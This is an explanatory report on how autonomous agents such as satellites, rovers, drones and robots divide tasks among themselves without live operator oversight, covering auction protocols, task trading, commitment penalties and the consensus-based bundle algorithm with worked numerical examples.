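# How autonomous agents negotiate who does which task without human supervision, and what can go wrong

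## The problem: dividing work among machines that cannot reach their operators

Task allocation means deciding which agent does which task. An agent can be a satellite, a drone, a warehouse robot or a piece of software, so long as it chooses its own actions. In most fleets the operator, the person or team responsible for the agents, decides who does what, often using a central scheduling program. In decentralized task allocation, the agents decide among themselves. Each agent works from local information and the messages it receives, and follows a protocol, which is a set of rules for which messages it may send, in what order, and what they commit it to. The agents aim to reach consensus, where they all hold the same record of who does what.

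NASA's four Starling satellites have divided up observations in orbit this way, and NASA built its CADRE lunar rovers to explore the same way. Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and writes messages, divide work by conversation. Often no person supervises the negotiation while it runs, for reasons that vary by system.

### Why no operator is at hand

Distance is the plainest reason a machine may be unable to reach its operators in time. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, too far to steer a rover live. Light takes twelve and a half minutes to travel that far, so a message and its reply take twenty-five. The delay grows when Mars is farther away. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the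 one-way trip at about twenty minutes, by which time the rover has already acted on its previous instruction. For about two weeks every two years, when Mars appears close to the Sun, NASA cannot send its rovers anything new, so it loads their commands in advance.

A lone rover with a list of waypoints can tolerate a delay in reaching its operators. Delay is harder on a team, because when one member breaks down, the others' tasks may have to change, and asking operators on Earth who should take over takes at least one signal round trip. NASA gives much the same reason for letting distant spacecraft decide together, since an exchange with the ground can take minutes or hours.

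Satellites near Earth face a different problem because they lose contact when the ground station drops below the horizon. *OrbitChain* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated five satellite constellations over 24 hours with ten ground stations, and in more than half of cases a satellite waited at least an hour for its next contact. Fire crews often need updates on a wildfire every 30 minutes, according to *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026). Ten stations is a small network, and more stations or relays through other satellites would shorten the wait.

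Machines that lose contact with their operators for a while can sometimes follow a plan made in advance instead of negotiating. In the system that Li and colleagues built, a computer on the ground works out which satellite should run which part of an image analysis, and the operators upload the finished plan. The main calculation takes under thirty seconds for ten satellites, and they repeat it only when the constellation or the workload changes. This works because orbits are predictable. Negotiation is useful when new tasks appear, or agents fail, between one contact and the next.

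In war, the enemy cuts the link between drones and their operators. A drone that lost contact used to fall back on its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019), the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA's CODE program had drones collaborate instead. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) describes tests in Arizona in which aircraft planned and allocated mission objectives among themselves. A commander supervised at first, but the aircraft continued without live human direction once communications were degraded or denied, according to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that flying drones without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine.

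The remaining reason is that people are too slow or too few. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) describes software from the company Swarmer that lets drones exchange targets and choose which of them carries the right payload. The founder says it cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network made 207,152 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The satellite-tracking site KeepTrack says onboard software makes the decision. These maneuvers don't involve dividing work, but if a fleet renegotiated its tasks at a similar rate, an operator would have no time to read the proposals.

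### What goes missing with the operator

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. When the system divides work among agents, the operator sets the goal, breaks ties when two agents are equally suited to a task, notices when a plan is bad, and withdraws it.

Operators of Mars rovers put a lot of effort into noticing mistakes before a drive. Human planners normally sketch a rover's route, with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. When Anthropic's Claude models drew the route for two drives in December 2025, engineers at NASA JPL still ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) finds that people also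 mainly contain the model's failures when language models direct robot teams. They catch invented plans, refuse unsafe actions and answer requests for help when a robot meets something unforeseen.

Agents that lose contact with their operator still have their goal. A fixed rule can settle ties in the operator's place, for example by giving the task to the agent with the lower serial number. Noticing problems and withdrawing tasks are much harder to do without the operator, because they often depend on facts that only the operator has, such as a road that closed this morning or a customer who cancelled.

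How much a broken link matters depends on how the operator was involved before it broke. The usual terms for this involvement come from the debate on weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (human in the loop), robots that act under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that act without any human input (out of the loop). DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses the same three terms for automated processes in general.

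Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision takes effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but the person can stop or change them. Someone who must sign each decision is therefore in the loop, however routine signing has become, while someone who has thirty seconds to veto a decision is on the loop.

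When the link fails, a team that needs its operator's approval for each allocation must stop until contact returns. If the operator only watches and steps in when needed, the team can keep working, but nobody can correct it, as when the commander lost contact in the CODE tests. Delay can also prevent intervention while the link is still working. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns that the speed of events will often make intervention impossible and that network delays add to the risk. Human Rights Watch had already classified robotic weapons as fully autonomous if a person watches them but the supervision is too limited to matter.

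One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks a route the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could object. A person can still adjust beforehand how readily the brakes respond, which Baum and Laux also count as oversight, provided people can revise the settings after seeing how the system behaved. An operator who is out of contact can exercise control only by setting limits in advance and reviewing the results later.

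### The allocation problem

*Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, a survey by Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022), describes the general problem as assigning a set of tasks to a set of robots, with each robot given an ordered list. The distance, time or energy a robot needs for a task depends on where the robot is and what else it has to do. The assignment must also satisfy constraints. A task may have a deadline or require a certain skill or two robots at once, and a robot may have a limited battery.

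Which solution is best depends on the objective, and two are standard. Write L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ for the lengths of the routes that the n robots travel. The least-total-cost objective, or MinSum, makes the sum L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ as small as possible. It suits a team that is short of fuel. The other objective, MinMax, makes the longest single route as short as possible, which suits a team that must finish early, since the job ends when the last robot does. (Some researchers minimize the average route instead. For a fixed number of robots that ranks allocations exactly as the total does.)

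Take two robots on a straight line. Robot A stands at 0 and robot B at 9. One task lies at 4 and the other at −5. Cost is distance travelled, and neither robot has to return to its starting point, a common assumption in robot routing that *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch* (2020) also makes. There are four ways to divide the work:

| Allocation | A travels | B travels | Total | Longest route |
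|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does both | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| B does both | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| A takes 4, B takes −5 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| A takes −5, B takes 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The 13 in the top row is for A going to 4 first and then to −5; the reverse order would give 14. The bottom row is best on both objectives, even though it assigns the task at 4 to B when A is nearer.

The two objectives can also conflict. If B starts at 14 instead of 9 and nothing else changes, A can still do both tasks by traveling a distance of 13. Sending A to −5 and B to 4 raises the total distance to 5 + 10 = 15 but shortens the longest route from 13 to 10. An operator who wants to save fuel should let B sit idle, and an operator in a hurry should send both.

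*Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured this conflict in 300 simulated missions in which four robots had to visit ten targets on a grid. The simulations varied how many future tasks a robot could claim at once (its maximum bundle length). With every message arriving, raising the limit from one task to twelve cut total travel under one widely used method from 80.93 steps to 65.56, but lengthened the longest route from 23.41 steps to 34.09. Two other methods showed the same pattern more strongly. Robots with long bundles planned efficient routes, but a few of them ended up with most of the work. The limit therefore favours one objective over the other, and an operator who leaves it at its default makes that choice without noticing.

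Two robots can divide two tasks in only four ways, but four robots can divide ten tasks in 1,048,576 ways, or about a billion if the order in which each robot visits its tasks matters. As robots and tasks are added, finding the best allocation soon takes too much computation, so most practical methods look for a good one instead. Agents that allocate tasks among themselves must also work with partial information and a radio link that may drop messages.

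Ownership also matters. If A and B belong to one owner, only the team's result counts, and the owner has no reason to have either robot mislead the other. If they belong to different owners who each pay for their own robot's travel, each owner would like the other's robot to do both tasks. The allocation that costs 10 is still the cheapest for the pair, but each owner has a reason to exaggerate its robot's costs. Separate ownership causes trouble even without that motive. In *SpaceX*, De Selding reports SpaceX's complaint to the US communications regulator that other satellite operators supply wrong positions for their satellites or none at all.

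### The ways a negotiation can fail

This report distinguishes five kinds of failure because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A false report is a cause and the other four are outcomes, so several can occur in the same negotiation.

- The agents agree on a poor allocation. Each task has one robot and everyone holds the same record, but A goes to 4 and B to −5, for a total of 18 where 10 was possible. Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, explain one way this comes about: a task that looks best for one robot can lower the team's result if it keeps another robot from a more valuable assignment.

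- The agents reach no agreement. In many protocols each agent sends bids, which state what a task would cost it or how well it would do the task. If every new bid changes what the tasks are worth to the other agents, they may revise their bids in turn, and the assignments can then oscillate indefinitely, as Rossano and colleagues point out. A rule that freezes the bids ends the cycle, at some cost in the quality of the result.

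- The agents duplicate a task or leave one unassigned. Suppose a message goes missing, both robots drive to 4, and neither goes to −5. Together they travel 9, less than the cheapest complete allocation, so a low total is no proof that the team did the work. Nor is a conflict-free allocation, one in which no task has more agents than it needs. The formal definition that Rossano and colleagues use allows each task at most one robot, and a task with no robot at all satisfies it.

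- An agent makes a false report, through a fault or on its owner's behalf. If B's position sensor fails and B reports that it stands at −4, the cheapest allocation appears to send A to 4 and B to −5, for a total of 5. The robots then travel 18.

- The agents reach an agreement that the operator would have refused. Suppose the operator learns, after losing contact, that the ground at −5 has become unsafe. The robots report their costs truthfully, settle on the allocation that costs 10 and hold identical records of it, and A drives to −5. A check on the costs or the records would find nothing wrong, because the fact that mattered never reached either robot.

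## Auctions: how bids assign tasks, and why a correct auction can give a poor result

In a task auction, each robot bids the resources it would need to do a task, and the lowest bidder gets the task. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) surveys robot teams that divide work this way. Each robot plans only its own work, so the team needs no central planner, and a robot can react to a local change at once. The survey names two main drawbacks. Auctions came with few guarantees about the quality of the result, and designers had no established method for writing the formula that robots use to calculate bids. Either drawback can lead to a poor allocation even when every message arrives and every robot bids honestly.

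### The Contract Net protocol

Auctions among machines began with networks of computers that had to share a large problem. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gave each computer one of two roles for a given task. The manager has a task that needs doing, and the contractor does it. A contractor can also split its task into parts and become the manager of those parts.

Smith's main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a task announcement with four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, and they must give their position and the name and type of each sensor.

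Each computer that qualifies ranks the announcement against others it has received. For this task, nearer managers rank higher, so each computer waits until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from, in case a nearer one makes an announcement, and then sends its bid. Computer 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors. A Contract Net bid can therefore describe the bidder without giving a price, which leaves the manager to judge how well the bidder would do the task.

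The manager then sends an award. Computer 25 needs a mix of sensors that covers its whole area, and its award instructs computer 42 to use two of the three. The contractor can send interim reports during the work, and it sends a final report with the results. The manager can cancel at any point with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

Much of the protocol deals with things going wrong. A late bid does little harm, since at worst the manager picks a less suitable contractor. If nobody bids, the manager can ask the other agents to reply immediately, saying whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. It can then wait or loosen its conditions. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

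Smith also accepted some inefficiency to send fewer messages. Bids are binding, and a computer may have several open at once, so it can win several tasks together. It does them in the order the awards arrived, so an urgent task can wait behind a trivial one. Letting winners refuse an award would prevent this but would require at least one more message per award.

### Sequential single-item auctions

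The Contract Net fixes the form of the messages but leaves the designer to decide what goes into a bid and how to choose the winner. For robots that have to visit a set of places, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006), in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, settle both with one formula. Write T(r) for the set of tasks that robot r already holds, and PC(r, S) for the cost of the cheapest route from r's position through all the tasks in a set S. The robot's bid on a new task t is its marginal cost, the extra cost of adding t to the tasks it holds:

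bid(r, t) = PC(r, T(r) ∪ {t}) − PC(r, T(r))

The auction runs as follows:

1. Every robot starts with no tasks.
2. Each robot bids its marginal cost on every task that nobody holds.
3. The lowest bid wins, and the robot that made it adds that one task to its set.
4. The robots work out new bids and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no task is left.
5. Each robot follows the cheapest route through its tasks.

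The robots don't need an auctioneer because each one listens to all the bids and picks out the lowest. This works only if they all hear the same bids, but consensus-based auctions relax that condition. Finding the best route through many tasks takes a lot of computation, so a robot can instead keep its existing route and try inserting the new task at each position in it.

In the example from the previous section, robot A stands at 0 and robot B at 9, with tasks at 4 and −5. The auction takes two rounds:

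| Round | Task | A bids | B bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | A wins this task |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 14 | Still open |
| 2 | −5 | 9 | 14 | A wins this task |

A's second bid is 9 because its shortest route through both tasks is 13 and it had already committed to travelling 4. The total distance is 13, although the best allocation requires only 10. Both robots bid correctly, but the first-round bids didn't reflect how winning one task would change the distance to the other. A won the task at 4 by a margin of only 1, and winning it raised the distance A had to travel for the task at −5 from 5 to 9.

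Reselling the task corrects this. If A pays B to take over the task at 4, A's route shrinks from 13 to 5, which saves 8, and B has to travel 5. Any payment between 5 and 8 leaves both better off, and the total distance falls to 10.

Parallel auctions ignore the interaction between tasks, because the robots bid on every task at once and never revise their bids. A again wins both tasks, with bids of 4 and 5, although the trip to both comes to 13 rather than 9. Koenig and colleagues prove that the total from a parallel auction can exceed the smallest possible total by an arbitrarily large factor. In their example, a row of robots faces a distant row of tasks. Each robot makes the long trip to the task opposite it, although one robot could have made the trip and visited them all.

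In a combinatorial auction, robots bid on whole sets of tasks, and an auctioneer picks the combination of bids that covers every task with the lowest total. Here the auctioneer would pick A's bid of 5 for the task at −5 and B's bid of 5 for the task at 4, which is the best allocation. The number of sets makes this method difficult. With ten tasks, each robot has 1,023 sets to evaluate, and choosing the winning combination is also a hard computation.

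Robots can bid only on the most promising sets of tasks. Dias, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Tutorial on Auction-Based Robot Coordination at ICRA 2006*, report tests with three robots and five clusters of four tasks. Parallel auctions gave an average total of 426.5, against an optimum of about 184. Bidding on every set of up to three tasks took about 20,500 bids and gave 247.9. Bidding only on sets of neighbouring tasks took about 1,100 bids and matched the optimum. In a separate example, the best possible total was 271.04, while a sequential auction gave 279.62 and parallel auctions gave 426.98.

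### How far an auction can fall short

*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) was the first paper to prove limits on how poor the result of such auctions can be, for several objectives and bidding rules. When the objective is to minimize total cost, a sequential auction with marginal-cost bids gives a total of at most twice the optimum. The proof assumes that the robots know the terrain, that the cost of a trip is the same for every robot and in both directions, and that a detour never has a lower cost than the direct route.

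At any point in the auction, let c be the shortest distance between an unallocated task and a place the team already covers (a robot's starting point or an allocated task). The robot whose route includes that place could travel to the task and back for at most 2c extra, so the lowest bid in that round is at most 2c. Over all the rounds, these distances add up to no more than the length of the shortest network of links that connects every task to some robot. The best set of routes is also such a network, so it can't be shorter. The total length of the auction's routes is therefore at most twice the optimum.

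The gaps in the example, 4 and 5, add up to 9. The best routes total 10 and the auction's routes total 13, which is below the argument's upper limit of 18.

The true worst case is between 1.5 and 2 times the optimum. Koenig and colleagues show that 1.5 can happen with robots at 0 and 2 and tasks at 1 and 3. Both robots bid 1 for the task at 1. If the robot at 2 wins the tie, it also wins the task at 3 and travels a total distance of 3. The robots could have travelled a combined distance of 2 by taking one task each.

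The guarantees are much weaker for other objectives. To keep the longest route short, each robot bids the length of its whole route with the new task included. The limit on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of robots. In the example, A still wins both tasks under this rule, so the longest route is 13 when it could have been 5. Rescue teams may care more about how long the average task waits for a robot. For that objective, the limit grows with the number of tasks. Neither of these two bidding rules can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best possible.

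Typical results are better than the worst cases. The *Tutorial on Auction-Based Robot Coordination at ICRA 2006* gives averages for two robots and ten scattered tasks:

| What the robots bid | Total distance | Longest route | Average arrival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra distance | 193.50 | 168.50 | 79.21 |
| Length of the whole route | 219.15 | 125.84 | 61.39 |
| Extra arrival time | 219.16 | 128.45 | 59.12 |
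| Best possible in each column | 189.15 | 109.34 | 55.45 |

Each bidding rule does best on the objective it was designed for. When robots bid the extra distance a task would add to their routes, their total distance was within 3% of the shortest possible, but the longest single route was 54% longer than necessary.

### Trading tasks after the auction

Trading does not always lead robots to the best allocation, even though one resale was enough to repair the two-robot example. Dias and colleagues describe such trading as a local search, in which the robots make one improvement after another and stop when no permitted trade lowers the total. Where they stop depends on which trades the protocol permits. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm sorted the trades into four types.

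A single-task contract moves one task from one agent to another, like the resale from A to B. It can fail when tasks lie close together. Suppose A, at 0, holds tasks at 20 and 21, and B is at 9. A has to travel 21. Selling only the task at 21 would shorten A's trip by 1 but add 12 to B's. Selling only the task at 20 would leave A's trip unchanged and add 11 to B's. Either sale would increase the total distance, so the robots are stuck at a local optimum, an allocation that no permitted trade improves although a better one exists. A cluster contract moves both tasks together, which shortens A's trip by 21 and adds only 12 to B's.

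In a swap, two robots exchange tasks. Suppose each robot has battery for only one task, and A holds the task at 4 while B holds the one at −5, for a total of 18. Neither can take the other's task without giving up its own, so they can reach the allocation with a total of 10 only by swapping.

Some improvements require three or more agents to exchange tasks at once, which a multi-agent contract allows. Suppose three robots are around a table, each with room for one task. Each robot's cost is 5 for its own task, 1 for the task held by the robot on its left and 10 for the task held by the robot on its right. If any two of them swap, their combined cost rises from 10 to 11. If all three pass their tasks to the right at once, the total cost falls from 15 to 3.

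Sandholm proved that agents can reach the best allocation in a finite number of trades if one contract may combine all four types. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) examines which deals this guarantee requires. In the paper's model, agents can pay each other, and they accept a deal if some set of payments leaves everyone involved better off. Such payments exist exactly when the deal improves the group's overall result, which in task allocation means lowering the total cost.

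If agents may make any deal of this kind, their trading must eventually end, because every deal lowers the total and the number of allocations is finite. It can't end before they reach the best allocation, because a single large deal that moved them straight there would still lower the total.

Endriss and colleagues proved that large deals can be necessary. For any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between separate groups of agents, there is a set of costs and a starting allocation for which the agents can reach the best allocation only by making that deal. So a protocol that forbids trades among more than three agents, for instance, can't guarantee the best result in general. Trading one task at a time is enough if a set of tasks always costs the sum of what each would cost alone. Travel costs don't add up this way. For example, A's two tasks cost 4 and 5 separately but 13 together.

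The theorem doesn't show how often real teams need the large deals, and searching for them takes time. Dias, Jones and colleagues report that when agents had a limited number of rounds, a mixture of single-task and cluster contracts did best. TraderBots, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, instead escapes local optima by letting one robot lead a small group. The leader collects the details of the group's tasks, looks for a cheaper way to divide them, and keeps the savings as its profit.

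### Failures that need no lost message

More trading helps only if the costs behind the bids are right. Suppose the bids in the two-robot example are estimates of energy use, at one unit of energy per unit of distance, but a worn wheel doubles A's consumption and A's software doesn't detect this. A still bids 4 and then 9, wins both tasks and uses 26 units. With correct figures, B would have won both tasks and used 14, the best possible result. A bid honestly, but B can't distinguish A's error from deliberate misreporting.

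The closer the bids, the smaller the error needed to change the result. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023) derives an interval around each cost within which the auction's result stays the same. In the example, the auction gives A both tasks as long as the wheel adds less than 25% to A's consumption. Beyond that, a correct bid from A on the task at 4 would exceed B's bid of 5. An operator could use such margins before a mission to find out which estimates need the most care. But a wide margin shows only that the result is stable, and a stable result may still be a poor allocation.

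A robot may discover its error on the way, after using energy it cannot recover. Dias, Jones and colleagues list three things it can do when a task turns out to cost more than it bid: sell the task, abandon it, or finish at a loss and estimate better next time. The robots that Koenig and colleagues describe share what they learn about the terrain, and when an obstacle blocks any robot's route, the whole team auctions its unvisited tasks again.

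Bids can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In the version of the example where B starts at 14, suppose each robot has one of the two tasks and the operator wants both finished quickly. If the robots trade on distance, B sells the task at 4 to A, because the sale shortens B's route by 10 and lengthens A's by only 8. The total distance falls, but the team finishes later, even though the trade followed every rule. Further trades can't correct this, because the robots judge each one by the same formula.

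An operator may care about more than distance. A warehouse robot that bids distance makes the same bid for a trip down an empty aisle as for an equally long trip through a crowd of workers. Dias and colleagues define a market-based system as one in which, among other things, the designer specifies how each robot's own costs relate to the team's objective, but they found no formal method for doing this. When one owner runs the whole team, the designer writes both the auction rules and the formula that robots use to calculate the costs they bid. Anything the formula omits is missing from every bid, so comparing bids won't reveal the omission.

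Finally, an award that was right when the robots made it can become wrong later. In a case from the *Tutorial on Auction-Based Robot Coordination at ICRA 2006*, robot A has committed to one task when another appears that is worth ten times as much, and A can't do both. A sells the old task to B, even though B needs more effort to do it, and takes the new one.

Resale can also help a team cope with a fault. In tests with 23 tasks, a robot whose laser or gyroscope failed auctioned off all its remaining tasks. The team completed 22 tasks on average, compared with 21 in runs without a fault, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The main effect of the fault was to increase the team's average travel by about 16%, from 121 metres to 140.

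### Withdrawing from a commitment

A robot can resell a task only if another robot is able and willing to take it. Otherwise one side has to break the agreement. In the Contract Net, the manager can do so at will by sending a termination message, even when the contractor has finished half the work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that this works because the agents are cooperative, so the contractor doesn't mind losing its work. Agents with different owners do mind, and the usual solution was to make their contracts binding whatever happened later.

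Owners could instead write exceptions into the contract, but they would have to foresee the events that might matter, and the list of combinations soon becomes too long to manage. If only one side can observe an event, that side also has a reason to lie about it.

Sandholm and Lesser's alternative is the leveled commitment contract, which sets a penalty for each side in advance. Either agent can withdraw at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The higher the penalty, the harder the contract is to leave.

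Suppose A and B have different owners, and B's owner agrees to take over the task at 4 for a payment of 6. B's trip costs 5, so its owner earns 1. A's owner pays 6 to avoid a cost of 8, saving 2. Before either robot moves, a customer offers B another job, and B can't do both. If the contract is binding, B has to refuse the job however profitable it is. If B can drop the contract without penalty, it will take the new job for any profit above 1, even when A's owner loses more than B's owner gains.

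With a penalty of 2, B's owner withdraws only if the new job brings a profit of more than 3. If the profit is 5, B's owner keeps 3 after paying the penalty, instead of earning 1, and the payment exactly covers the saving A's owner loses. The penalty works this well because it equals that loss, which owners may not know when they choose a penalty in advance.

An agent that wants to withdraw may also wait, because if the other side leaves first, the waiting agent is freed from the contract and collects a penalty instead of paying one. Both may then stay in a contract they would be better off leaving. Sandholm and Lesser proved that, even so, leveled commitment can raise the expected profit of both sides and allow some deals that neither would accept if they were binding. Their model has two agents who know the odds of receiving better offers and care only about average profit.

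Easier withdrawal also changes how agents bid. An agent can bid on a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and pay to withdraw if the task no longer looks worthwhile. It can also accept a task that is profitable only in combination with another, and drop it if it doesn't get the other. Agents with different owners can therefore escape some local optima, because they can risk a step that loses money at first.

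In 2005, Dias and colleagues still listed suitable penalties for broken contracts among the open problems for robot teams. A penalty compensates the other owner but doesn't get the task done, and A may be too far away to take the task back by the time B withdraws. Withdrawal also depends on an agent noticing that something has changed, so it can't help when only the operator knows that the ground at −5 has become unsafe.

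## Agreement without an auctioneer

An auctioneer is a single point of failure. If it breaks down during an auction, the bidders may have no record of who won what, and a robot that loses contact with it can neither bid nor learn the result. The team can choose a replacement, but that takes more messages. If the network has split, each half may choose its own auctioneer, and the two may award the same task to different robots.

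The sequential auction in the previous section needs no auctioneer, but every robot must hear every bid before an auction round can end, which is slow when robots have to relay messages for one another. In *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017) simulated 20 robots dividing 200 tasks over networks about ten relays across, and the sequential auction took nearly 2,000 rounds of messages. The auction requires what they call global information consistency, meaning that all agents must agree on a piece of information before any of them builds on it. The consensus-based bundle algorithm requires only local information consistency, under which each agent acts at once on the best information it has and corrects its records when a neighbour's message contradicts them.

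### How the bundle algorithm works

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based auction algorithm, in which each robot holds one task at a time, and the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each robot can hold several. Bids in both are scores rather than the costs used in the previous section, so the highest bid wins.

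Each agent keeps these lists:

- its bundle, in the order in which it claimed the tasks
- its path, which holds the same tasks in the order in which it will do them, with the planned times
- the winner of each task, as far as the agent has heard
- the winning bid on each task
- timestamps showing how recent its information about each other agent is

The agents alternate between two phases. In the bundle-building phase, an agent scores every task outside its bundle, given the tasks already in the bundle. It ignores any task on which it can't beat the recorded winning bid, adds the highest-scoring remaining task to the end of its bundle, and records itself as that task's winner. It repeats these steps until no task qualifies or the bundle is full.

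In the consensus phase, agents send their lists to their neighbours and compare them entry by entry. An agent gives up a task if a neighbour's list shows a higher bid for it, and the agent with the lower serial number wins ties. If both lists name the same third agent as the winner, the newer entry replaces the older one. If agent A's list assigns a task to agent B and B's list assigns it to A, neither is claiming it, so the agent that receives the other's list clears its own entry.

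An agent that loses a task also releases every task it added to its bundle afterwards. It scored those later tasks assuming it would do the lost one, so their scores are no longer correct. It then rebuilds its bundle from that point.

### An exchange between three robots

In the running example, robot A stands at 0 and robot B at 9, with tasks at 4 and −5. Now a third robot, C, joins them at 6 with enough battery for one task. A ridge blocks the radio between A and C, so B relays their messages. A task is worth 20 points, minus one for each unit of distance the robot has travelled by the time it reaches the task. Each robot does its tasks in the order it claims them.

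A bids 16 for the task at 4. It would reach −5 after travelling 13, so it bids 7 for that task. B bids 15 and 6. C bids 18 for the task at 4 and then has no room for another. The table gives the winner and winning bid in each robot's record, including any new bid it makes after an exchange:

| Exchanges so far | Task | A's record | B's record | C's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | A, 16 | B, 15 | C, 18 |
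| 0 | −5 | A, 7 | B, 6 | None |
| 1 | 4 | A, 16 | C, 18 | C, 18 |
| 1 | −5 | A, 7 | A, 7 | B, 6 |
| 2 | 4 | C, 18 | C, 18 | C, 18 |
| 2 | −5 | A, 15 | A, 7 | A, 7 |
| 3 | −5 | A, 15 | A, 15 | A, 7 |
| 4 | −5 | A, 15 | A, 15 | A, 15 |

In the first exchange, B hears from both other robots and gives up both tasks, while A hears only B's lower bids and keeps its own bids. In the second exchange, B relays C's bid of 18 to A, and A loses the task at 4. Nobody has outbid A on the task at −5, but A had based its bid of 7 on going to 4 first. A releases the task and, because it can now go straight there, bids 15. If it had kept the old bid, a robot bidding 10 could have taken the task from it.

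The new bid takes two more exchanges to reach C. C's record already names A as the winner, so C compares timestamps and replaces 7 with the newer bid of 15. The robots now agree that A travels 5, C travels 2 and B stays where it is. They can't tell directly that they have finished, so they continue until nothing has changed for more than twice the number of rounds a message needs to cross the network, which here means more than four rounds.

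### Agents without a common clock

The example assumes that all the robots exchange messages at the same moment. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) explain in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* why this is hard to arrange. If the agents follow a shared clock and the rounds are long, fast agents sit idle. If the rounds are too short, slow agents miss some of them, which has the same effect as a network whose links keep changing. If each agent instead waits for all the others, one lost connection can stall the team.

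Their asynchronous version lets each agent build its bundle and compare records on its own schedule. Every winning bid has its own timestamp, and a table of more than thirty cases specifies how an agent handles a message, depending on whom the sender and receiver each record as the winner. Because messages can arrive out of order, an agent can't always tell which record is right. In some of these cases, it keeps its own entry and sends it out again for others to confirm or correct. An agent that receives a lower bid on a task it holds renews the timestamp on its own bid to show that the claim is still active.

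Agents pass on only new or relevant information, which saves bandwidth. In one test, eight agents that could each take up to five tasks divided 35 tasks among themselves using 956 messages, most of them sent in the first tenth of a second. The program never stops running, so the only sign of agreement is that the messages stop, which would also happen if a radio failed.

A release message, which withdraws a robot's claim to a task, may arrive after the recipient has recorded a stronger bid from another robot. In the one-task version that *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tested, the message clears an entry only if the entry matches the claim the sender is giving up, so it can't erase the stronger bid.

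### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues proved that the agents reach a conflict-free allocation if their scores have diminishing marginal gain. This means that an agent's score for a task never rises because the agent has added another task to its bundle. If cᵢⱼ(b) is agent i's score for task j when it holds bundle b, then for any other task k:

cᵢⱼ(b) ≥ cᵢⱼ(b with k added at the end)

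A later proof by Johnson and colleagues shows why this is enough. No agent can beat the team's highest bid, now or later, because adding tasks never raises a score. That bid therefore spreads to every agent and stays in place. The same reasoning then applies to the highest remaining bid, and so on until no bids are left.

With N tasks and a network D relays across, the agents agree within 2 × N × D rounds. The factor of 2 allows time for both the news of a withdrawn bid and the new bid to cross the network. In the three-robot example, the limit is eight rounds, and the robots needed four. The proof assumes that every message arrives, that the network stays connected, that the tasks don't change during the negotiation, and that an agent always calculates the same score in the same situation.

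The other guarantee is that the team's total score is at least half the highest possible total. It also requires that an extra task never lowers an agent's total score. Suppose the highest bid is c, and the best allocation gives that task to a different agent. Moving the task to the highest bidder loses whatever the other agent earned from it, which is at most c because nobody bid more. The winner's other tasks may also lose value, again by at most c. Each accepted bid therefore accounts for at most twice its value in the best total, so the best total is at most twice what the team achieves.

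The result can be as low as half the optimum. Suppose robots A and B can each take one task. A can do either of two tasks for 10 points, while B can do only the first, also for 10. If A takes the first task, B has nothing to do and the team earns 10 points instead of 20. Results are usually much better. Johnson and colleagues cite tests in which the algorithm achieved at least 93% of the optimum.

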